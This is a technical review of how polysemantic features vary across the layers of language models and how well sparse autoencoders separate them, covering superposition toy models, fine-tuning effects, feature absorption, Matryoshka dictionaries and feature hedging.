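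The training loss can raise L0 too. If all activations double, the squared reconstruction error quadruples but the sparsity penalty only doubles. The same λ is therefore a weaker penalty at layers with larger activations, so more latents stay active there. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) rescaled the activations before training for a similar reason, since their raw size can vary by orders of magnitude between parts of a model.

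Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind that covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). The researchers trained several SAEs per layer with different values of the sparsity penalty λ, so a user can choose a high or low L0 at almost any depth. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy changes smoothly from layer to layer. Comparing L0 between layers means little unless the reconstructions are equally good.

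*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) fixes L0 instead. Its SAEs keep an average of 50 latents active in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, so differences between layers appear in the reconstruction error rather than in L0. In the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, a much smaller collection by an individual developer, 50 latents account for 98.9 percent of the variance at layer 11 of 30 but only 87.3 percent at the last layer. The final activations may be harder to describe with a few directions, but that again would not mean that each direction has several roles.

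Even within GPT-2 Small, L0 follows a different pattern in attention outputs than in the residual stream. In Kissane and colleagues' attention-output SAEs, L0 is 3 at layer 0, between 15 and 21 at layers 1 to 10, and 8 at layer 11. If L0 measured mixing, the last layer would be the most mixed according to the residual-stream SAEs but among the least mixed according to the attention-output SAEs.

Ratings of individual latents would be more informative, but neither of the two large collections includes the final quarter of the layers. GPT-4o rated latents from layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and human raters assessed latents from layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Both sets of ratings were meant to compare types of SAE. A later version of Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 3 models, uses a training penalty that prevents latents from being active very often. This penalty would suppress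 many of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found were more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, so a comparison across depth could miss them.

SAEs trained separately on each layer also have separate dictionaries. Training a single SAE on all layers does not fully solve this, because individual latents are often active at only one layer for a given token, according to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*.

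### A test with ambiguous words

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested a narrow form of kind (a) by checking whether the same latent responds to two meanings of one word. Their dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word's meaning differs, such as "space" where astronauts walk and "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they recorded which latent was most active at the word. They calculated specificity as the share of different-meaning pairs in which the most active latent also differed.

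In GPT-2 Small, specificity improved from about layer 6 of 12 onwards, while L0 and reconstruction error rose. This suggests that the SAEs separate word meanings better in later layers, and contradicts the idea that a high L0 indicates mixing.

Specificity has a serious weakness, though. An SAE that activates latents at random gets the highest possible score, because its top latent almost always differs between two sentences. Minegishi and colleagues point this out and recommend also checking whether the top latent stays the same when the meaning does. In their layer 4 results, for example, SAEs trained on attention outputs had much higher specificity than SAEs trained on the residual stream or MLP outputs, but a lower F1 score, which depends on recognising pairs with the same meaning. A higher L0 could also inflate specificity in late layers if more latents compete to be the most active.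 The method also uses only the top latent, which may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

### How shared words distort the comparison

Tests of kind (a) often measure whether the same neurons respond to two different concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa showed in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (April 2026) that the result depends heavily on whether the examples share a word. If a neuron fires on both "river bank" and "savings bank", it may be detecting the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings. A standard test would then wrongly count two triggers instead of one.

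They selected 407 ambiguous words from a corpus with hand-labelled meanings and built pairs of sentences in four conditions, with the same or a different word and the same or a different meaning. For each pair they measured how similar the MLP activations were at the target word. They summarised the results in a ratio:

R_lex = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

Each M is an average similarity, and its subscript shows what the two sentences share. If sharing a word adds L to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds S, then R_lex = (L − S) / (L + S). This ratio is 0 if the two matter equally and 1 if only the word matters. The two effects add up almost exactly in the data, which justifies this reading.

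In all nine transformers tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word increased similarity more than sharing a meaning did. The table gives the ratio for GPT-2 Small and the share of active SAE latents that Ait Hou and Hwa classify as "sense-blind", meaning they respond about equally to both meanings of a word.

| Layer (of 12, from 0) | R_lex | Sense-blind, SAE with 32,000 latents | Sense-blind, SAE with 128,000 latents |
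|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 24% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.45 | 18% | 22% |
| 11 | 0.29 | 29% | 26% |

Under the additive reading, the shared word accounts for about 87 percent of the range in similarity at layer 0 and 65 percent at layer 11. In LLaMA-2-13B, R_lex is 0.91 at the first of 40 layers and 0.26 at the last, although it rises temporarily in the middle. ELECTRA, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, is an exception to the general decline. Its R_lex falls to 0.25 at layer 6, then rises to 0.54 at layer 11.

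The distortion is thus usually largest in the early layers, so a test that ignores it can overstate their mixing relative to late layers. This does not overturn the sparse-probing result, since phrases such as "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common. The size of the correction is also uncertain. A conservative adjustment for word detectors removed the label from about 10 percent of the GPT-2 neurons classed as polysemantic.

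The answer also depends on which layers are compared. Similarity between activations is high in the early layers, lowest in the middle and somewhat higher again at the end. Overlap would therefore appear to grow with depth if only the middle and late layers were compared, but could appear to shrink if the first and last were. The late rise also occurs for pairs that share neither a word nor a meaning, so it seems to be a general change in the activations. Ait Hou and Hwa suggest that activations converge as they approach the output vocabulary.

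### Where to draw the line

The sense-blind percentages depend on a threshold. The researchers called a latent sense-blind if the difference between its average activations for the two meanings, divided by the standard deviation, was below 0.5. With only about ten sentences per meaning, chance alone produces errors of roughly 0.45 in this ratio, so many individual classifications must be unreliable. The rise at layer 11 in the smaller SAE amounts to about one extra sense-blind latent per word.

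A latent that responds equally to both meanings of a word does not necessarily detect that word. One latent at layer 8 responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fired on almost half of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it as encoding word form, but it cannot be detecting any particular word. It looks more like one of the dense latents that other researchers have linked to position or confidence.

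Under a stricter threshold, neurons show almost no trend across layers. Fewer than 1 percent of GPT-2's neurons differ between meanings by more than two standard deviations at any layer (0.88 percent at layer 0 and 0.72 percent at layer 11). A trend can also disappear entirely under better measurement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew their earlier claim that polysemanticity changes with depth in a six-layer non-transformer model, after the change did not appear with continuous measures. Since late 2026, researchers who audit individual neurons have also disputed how common kind (a) is at any depth.

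### What is known about kinds (b) and (c)

The closest measure of how kind (b) varies with depth is the count of suppression neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues and Lad and colleagues found to be most common in the final layers. The neuron that suppresses years is an example of kind (b), but both groups classified neurons by their effect on the vocabulary and did not check what triggers each one. The counts are also biased towards late layers, where multiplying a neuron's output by the unembedding captures most of its effect. An early neuron acts largely through later layers, so the same calculation could easily miss a mismatch between its trigger and its effect.

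To compare kind (c) across layers, researchers must measure what individual units do in several tasks at every depth. The ablation of head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small covered two tasks and one layer. It shows that a late head can do two unrelated jobs, but early heads might do so just as often.

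## Why would one late-layer feature take on several roles?

Head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small copies digits and also completes web addresses. A shortage of dimensions may have forced two unrelated jobs into the same head, or the head may perform a single operation that is useful for both. These are two proposed causes of mixing in general. Either kind of mixing could also arise because the same vector has to serve both the next token and later ones, or because developers often train a finished model again for particular tasks.

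### Too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions, and worked out when it pays. Their network squeezes a list of features, x, into a shorter vector h, then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of its direction with h, adding a constant from b, and replacing a negative result with zero.

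Take three features and two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, and the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. If every feature is either 0 or 1 and b is zero, the readings are:

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
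|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

With one active feature, the interference does no harm because ReLU removes it. Two active features weaken each other, and three cancel out completely. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, the expected error is

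3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third. If it always outputs the third feature's average value, its expected error is p(1 − p). For p = 0.01, that is 0.0099, about 65 times the triangle's error of 0.00015. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and the triangle's error is larger for more common features.

Trained networks follow the same pattern. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap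 of about 0.31, which ReLU does not remove. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlaps as the harmful kind because they can make an absent feature look present. The networks partly compensate by learning slightly negative constants, which cancel small false readings.

Which features share dimensions depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, while features that always occur together get perpendicular ones if there is room. Superposition therefore combines features that rarely occur together, and these are often unrelated. This makes it a good candidate explanation for kind (a), in which a unit fires on unrelated inputs. It is a weaker explanation for kind (c), a role that changes with context, because each feature in the toy network keeps its own direction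 and meaning. The mixing appears only in units that respond to several directions at once.

### Crowding at the output

At the end of a language model, the shortage of dimensions is a matter of arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and its unembedding has a vector for each of about 256,000 tokens. At most 2,304 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known bound on how well vectors can avoid each other. For N vectors of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

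√((N − m) / (m(N − 1)))

In Gemma 2 2B, two token vectors typically overlap by about 0.02. If a neuron raises one token's logit by 10 by adding a multiple of that token's vector, the logit of a token with this overlap rises by only 0.2, but many tokens' logits shift slightly at once.

Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and found that the average squared overlap was close to 1/m, as their theory predicts. Random directions would give the same average, so this result shows that tokens share dimensions, but not that training arranged them better than chance.

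The shared dimensions also limit which sets of scores a model can produce. Suppose we stack the logits for many contexts into a matrix L, with one row per context, and the corresponding final vectors into a matrix H. Then

L = H W_Uᵀ, so rank(L) ≤ m

Every row of L combines the same m patterns of scores, however many contexts there are. Because of this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, a late unit generally cannot change one token's logit without changing at least one other.

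Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that the limit is weaker than it looks, because a model with as few as two dimensions can in principle rank the correct token first and give it the right probability. They find a greater problem in training. The error signal, which has one entry per token, loses 95 to 99 percent of its magnitude as it passes back through the unembedding to the other layers. To isolate the effect, they trained models of about 2 billion parameters with identical transformer layers and varied only the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second prediction pathway to ease both problems. Models with such a pathway could help test whether crowding at the output causes late units to mix roles. If it does, these models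 should have less mixing.

There is also evidence that natural text does not need so many output dimensions. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings in the Pythia models' training data, then fitted these frequencies with a logit matrix of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The fit matched the frequencies far more closely than the predictions of any Pythia model did, including the largest. The comparison favours the fit, because the fitting procedure could choose the best vector for every string, while a transformer has to compute its vectors. Izzo also leaves open whether the result would hold for many more strings. Still, the result suggests that the softmax bottleneck is not the main reason these models' predictions differ from the data.

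The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a shortage of dimensions would mix features throughout the model unless late layers held more features or used fewer of the available dimensions. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that late layers use fewer dimensions. It reports effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation in the activations. In OLMo2 13B, which has 40 layers, the normalised effective rank was about 0.05 in the middle layers and fell below 0.01 in the last fifth. However, the measurement used one averaged vector per text, and a few very large directions can lower effective rank while many smaller ones remain in use.

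A better test would vary superposition directly. In Liu and colleagues' toy network, with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, changing only the weight decay (a training setting that shrinks the weights) moved the network between storing about as many features as it had dimensions and storing nearly all 1,000. If late units in language models had just as many unrelated triggers at any weight decay, that would be evidence against superposition as the cause.

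### Serving the next token and later ones

The training loss is a sum over all positions, so the computation at one token can reduce it both by helping to predict the next token and by helping to predict much later ones.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways helpful information could reach later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature because it will be useful later, even though it is irrelevant to the next token, so the vector gains a second kind of content. With breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token are also the ones that help later, so the same feature has a second use.

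To separate the two, the researchers developed myopic training, which blocks the training signal from the loss at one position back to the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training does not reward it for making them useful to later positions.

They first tried this on an artificial task designed to require preparation. The model receives a series of random numbers. At each position it must output either the current number or, with probability p, the following sum:

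sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer transformer learned to compute each sine when its number arrives, which is much easier than computing all ten at the end. With p = 0.3, its normalised error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. It computed the sines in advance even with p = 0.01, when about 90 percent of them are never needed.

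In the second layer's output, the current sine and the sum of the earlier sines lay along different directions, so the vector served two purposes without any single feature having to do so. Two demands on a vector therefore do not by themselves produce mixed features.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained four versions of a 12-layer GPT-2 on passages of 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss |
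|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Earlier activations supplied by a frozen, normally trained model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Not preparing for later positions raised the myopic model's loss by only 0.12, so most of the useful information from earlier tokens was available without that preparation. The third version could specialize entirely in predicting the next token, but this improved its loss by only 0.02, so the two uses evidently competed very little. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the benefit of pre-caching grew with size. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiments might miss preparation for more distant text.

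In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that myopic training raised the loss more in very small models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29. Grammatical features developed about equally well with or without myopic training, but preparing for later tokens mattered more for a feature that tracked a token's position in its story. They also give a third reason why a feature may appear where it does not help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature useful at one position may show up at others.

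For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, they ablated individual SAE latents and compared their effects on near and distant predictions:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

Latents for program code and other formal structure were especially common at both extremes of Q. When Rofin and colleagues trained linear predictors of tokens several positions ahead, the predictors made more use of latents with a low Q, although one might expect those with a high Q to be the most useful for this task. The researchers take this result as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

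Neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs is a convincing cause of mixing near the end of a model. A unit in the last layer would have a Q of zero, and Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B usually matter little to later tokens. Rofin and colleagues observed a related trend in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its deeper layers represented squares that affect the next legal moves increasingly well relative to other squares. The pressure to both predict the next token and help with later ones should therefore be strongest in earlier and middle layers. Showing that this pressure causes mixing in late layers would require finding late units that have large effects on both the next token and later ones, and showing that the two effects need different descriptions.

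### One operation for several tasks

Late layers are a natural place for features to be reused because every task a language model performs ends with choosing a token. Two tasks that begin very differently can end with the same step, such as copying a word from the prompt.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two such tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. In the first, a passage introduces Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should answer "Matthew". In the second, the prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

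The researchers found the important attention heads with path patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers, then replaced one head's output in one run with its output from the other. They held the other heads fixed to measure that head's direct effect on the logits. They then repeated the process for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found, working backwards through the circuit, the set of components that produces the answer.

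Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. In the name task, heads in layers 12 and 13 direct attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, a different group of heads in layers 11 to 13 directs attention towards the right object. In the last step of both tasks, "mover" heads, the most important of which are in layers 15 to 19, raise the score of the word they attend to. The two circuits share 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78 percent.

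An intervention supported this account. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly. The heads that direct attention away from names were active, but they treated all the colours alike. Merullo and colleagues made three of these heads, and a head in layer 19 that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and no correct answer became wrong. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the researchers expected from the name task.

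The mover heads perform the same operation in different tasks, like the neurons that add both numbers and months, so they are not examples of kind (c). The head in layer 19 apparently also performs the same operation in both tasks, but its importance varies. It is the most important head in the name task, where it lowers the score of the repeated name, but it is nearly inactive in the colour task until someone intervenes.

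It is uncertain how far this extends to other tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that they expected to need similar steps, and they acknowledge that overlap is hard to measure. The 78 percent figure depends on a cut-off at the top 2 percent of heads and leaves out MLP neurons. They also note that in GPT-2 Small, the known circuit for choosing a number greater than another shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

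*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some of the heads behind a task in symbols also affected a version in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, though, so the overlap could come from how the model weighs evidence or merely from how it produces "yes" and "no". This ambiguity is a particular concern in late layers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need tasks that require the same reasoning but different forms of answer. If a late unit's effect then required a different description in each task, reuse of one operation would no longer explain it.

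### Training for particular tasks

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a task such as following instructions. The new training signal enters at the output, close to the late layers. If late units gained a new role and kept their old one, the result would be mixing of kind (c).

The early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues compared the activations of a 12-layer BERT before and after fine-tuning. Training it to answer questions about a passage, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, mainly changed the top layers, while training it to analyse grammar changed the model from about layer 5 onwards. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019)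 restored groups of eight layers in a fine-tuned 24-layer BERT to their weights from before fine-tuning, and concluded that the top group mattered most for what the model had learned about the task.

These changes did not erase the earlier training. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found a correlation above 0.5 between the original and fine-tuned representations, even in the higher layers. Merchant and colleagues could still recover most grammatical information from the fine-tuned models, and they found that sentences unlike the fine-tuning examples produced activations much closer to the original ones. Kind (c) might produce this pattern across a whole layer, with new behavior on one kind of text and the old behavior on another, but Merchant and colleagues did not examine single units.

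Larger and more recent models show the same concentration of change near the end. Zhao and colleagues compared original and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. In the largest OLMo2 model, which has 64 layers, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The trend clearly changed, but the final activations remained very similar. Effective rank dropped near the end in both the original and fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning did not cause the drop.

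Zhao and colleagues infer that new information overwrites existing features in the top layers. Overwriting would replace a unit's role with another and would not necessarily leave it with two, so a layer can change a great deal without becoming more mixed.

The layers that change most during fine-tuning are also not always the ones that matter most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that weight changes grew towards the upper layers, but changes near the middle best predicted improved performance. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning only a block of middle layers gave 37.5 percent accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 28 percent for a standard method that adjusts all layers.

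*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) gives even more reason for caution. It restored the original weights of a fine-tuned 32-layer model four layers at a time, for five sets of training examples. For four of the sets, restoring layers 0 to 3 reduced the score to below 22, while restoring any later group left it at 47 or more. For the fifth set, restoring the last four layers had the largest effect, leaving the score at 35, compared with 54 after restoring the first four.

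Measures of whole layers can also hide changes in individual features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations before and after fine-tuning pointed in very similar directions but activated substantially different SAE latents. Which latents changed depended on the task and the layer. The SAEs were trained on the original model, so some of the difference may reflect a poor fit to the fine-tuned one.

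Fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of late mixing, because GPT-2 Small was trained only to predict text and has a late head that appears to do two jobs. To test whether fine-tuning adds to the mixing, researchers could track the same late units throughout fine-tuning. They would need to show by ablation that a unit contributes to the new task and still performs its original role on other text. If units usually lost their original roles, that would be evidence against fine-tuning as a source of mixing.

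### Whether to split a unit or describe it better

If a unit combines roles through superposition, because the model has too few dimensions, those roles should rarely be needed at the same time but may otherwise be unrelated. If the model is instead reusing an operation, the roles should share a step, and intervening on that step should have the same kind of effect in each task.

Researchers could test whether head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small has one role or several by forcing it to attend to a chosen token, first in a passage with repeated digits and then in a web address. If the head raised that token's score both times, copying might be enough to describe both jobs. If the relation between what it attends to and what it promotes changed, the head would be a stronger example of unrelated roles in one unit. The same question arises for SAE latents, but an SAE can itself merge features that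 are separate in the model.

The reason a feature has several roles affects whether a method should split it. When unrelated features share a unit, separating them describes the model more accurately. But splitting a copying operation into separate components for names, colours and digits would hide that the model uses the same mechanism for all three. In that case, it is better to describe the unit more broadly.

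## How well do sparse autoencoders separate mixed features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can separate features that share neurons, but they do not reliably recover the model's own features. They may split one feature across several latents or combine several features in one latent. Some of these errors lower the training loss. The loss also does not depend on the model's output, so SAEs mainly address mixing of kind (a), in which a unit fires on unrelated inputs. Most tests have used layers near the middle of a model, and there are few results from late layers.

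### How a sparse dictionary separates overlapping features

Consider again the toy network that stores three features in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has three latents whose directions match the three features. When only the first feature is active, the activation vector is (1, 0). The three directions add up to zero, so the SAE can rebuild this vector exactly in several ways:

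| Latent activations | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | λ |
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 4λ |

Both rows have zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty favours the first, which is the correct description. Dictionary size also matters, because an SAE with two latents could not give each of the three features its own direction. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers choose dictionaries with many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and common dictionary sizes for it are about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

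The sparsity penalty favours any description with few active latents, whether or not those latents match the features the model uses. They do match in the toy network, but often don't in a language model.

### Rules for choosing the active latents

The original penalty also makes active latents too weak. If a feature has strength a, and a latent with activation z represents it alone, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, which is always below the true strength. Several newer variants avoid this by limiting the number of active latents more directly. If p = W_enc x + b is the encoder's output before any entry becomes zero, the rules are:

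| Variant | Which latents stay active |
|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | Every latent with p above zero; a penalty keeps activations small |
| TopK | The K latents with the largest p on each token |
| BatchTopK | The B × K largest values of p across a batch of B tokens |
| JumpReLU | Every latent with p above its own learned threshold θ |

BatchTopK lets a complicated token use more latents than a simple one, while the average stays at K per token. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking of activations across the batch, so a token's active latents no longer depend on the other tokens.

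*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE variants on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. With fewer than 100 active latents per token, BatchTopK gave the best reconstructions, followed by TopK and JumpReLU, and the original ReLU version gave the worst. Most of the differences became small between 100 and 500 active latents. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other tests. ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents were the best at detecting a concept from a single latent.

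### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, one broad latent often splits into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each narrow latent is easy to interpret, but if the model uses "punctuation" as a single feature, the larger SAE no longer has a latent for it. In a related error called feature composition, an SAE merges independent features that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent for red triangles.

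Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one feature always implies another, as "elephant" implies "animal". Let the two features be perpendicular directions e and a, each of length one. On the token "elephant", the model's activation is a + e. An SAE could represent it in either of these ways:

| | Animal latent | Elephant latent | Reconstruction | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coding | 1 × a | 1 × e | a + e | 2 |
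| Absorption | 0 | 1 × (a + e) | a + e | 1 |

To absorb the animal feature into the elephant latent, the SAE changes the elephant latent's decoder vector from e to a + e and the animal latent's encoder vector from a to a − e. The animal latent's activation is then 0 on elephants and still 1 on every other animal. Suppose a text has 100 tokens about animals, 20 of which are about elephants. The SAE uses 120 active entries without absorption and 100 with it, and reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

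Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved in general that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose both features occur together with probability p₁₁ and the broader one occurs alone with probability p₁₀. If each feature activates its own latent, the expected penalty is 2p₁₁ + p₁₀. Full absorption, where the narrower feature's latent represents both features when they occur together, reduces it to p₁₁ + p₁₀. The proof allows that latent's direction to be longer than one. Many SAEs fix the length at one, which would raise the latent's activation to about 1.41, but this is still less than the total of 2 from two separate activations. TopK variants have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees a place among the K active latents for another latent. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

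The animal latent now represents "animals except elephants", although its strongest examples would probably not reveal the exception. The elephant latent activates only on a narrow set of inputs, but its effect is broader. The SAE has thus created a mild form of kind (b).

### The first-letter experiments

To find absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature whose correct value they could check on every token, so they chose a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that stated the first letters of "tartan" and "mirth", then asked for the first letter of "dog". They trained a linear probe to read the letter from the activations at the token "dog" and looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe. They did this for every residual-stream SAE in Gemma Scope with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

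No SAE latent matched the probe's accuracy. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Letter latents in SAEs with many active latents tended to have high recall but low precision.

One latent at layer 3 of 26 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for "short" and its variants fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the S probe as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S", but had no significant effect when the researchers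 first removed the probe's direction from it. The latent was therefore supplying the word's first letter.

The researchers counted a case as absorption only if the main letter latents were completely inactive and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect. This test misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent stays weakly active. The researchers still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B (24 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents. This is a problem for safety monitoring, because a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate in some cases of deception without anyone noticing.

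### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, make absorption costly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 65,536 latents so that its first 2,048 latents also had to reconstruct the activation alone, as did its first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If x′_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

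loss = Σ_m ‖x − x′_m‖² + α L_aux

The sum covers the five dictionary sizes, and L_aux is an extra term that keeps latents from falling out of use. Suppose the animal latent is among the first 2,048 and the elephant latent is not. If the animal latent does not fire on elephants, the smallest dictionary misses both features and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if it does fire. The nested loss therefore favors general latents that fire on every example of their concept.

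At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 percent compared with 72) and took about 50 percent longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues also found that most variants separated concepts less well as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs generally did not.

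*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the training loss makes sparse autoencoders learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Hedging

A small dictionary has another problem. If it has a latent for animals but none for elephants, the animal latent can reduce the reconstruction error by including a little of the elephant direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. They demonstrated it with an SAE that had one latent and two features to represent. In terms of the earlier example, 5 percent of tokens are about elephants and 20 percent are about other animals. If the latent uses the same vector to read and to write, the squared errors are:

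| Latent's direction | Error on other animals | Error on elephants | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Animal plus about a quarter as much elephant | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |

The mixed latent has a lower average error, and the researchers' trained latent mixed the features in about these proportions. A stronger sparsity penalty would not help here, because "elephant" never occurs without "animal" and so never activates the latent on an extra token. Hedging also occurs between features that are merely correlated. If the correlation is negative, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature.

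Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in a language model by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further. Any old latents that contained parts of the newly represented features should lose those parts, which should shift their directions along those of the new latents. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this shift was greatest in dictionaries of up to about 4,000 latents, but it was still detectable at 65,536. In one case, part of the direction of an older latent for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets and other files, moved to a new latent for stylesheets.

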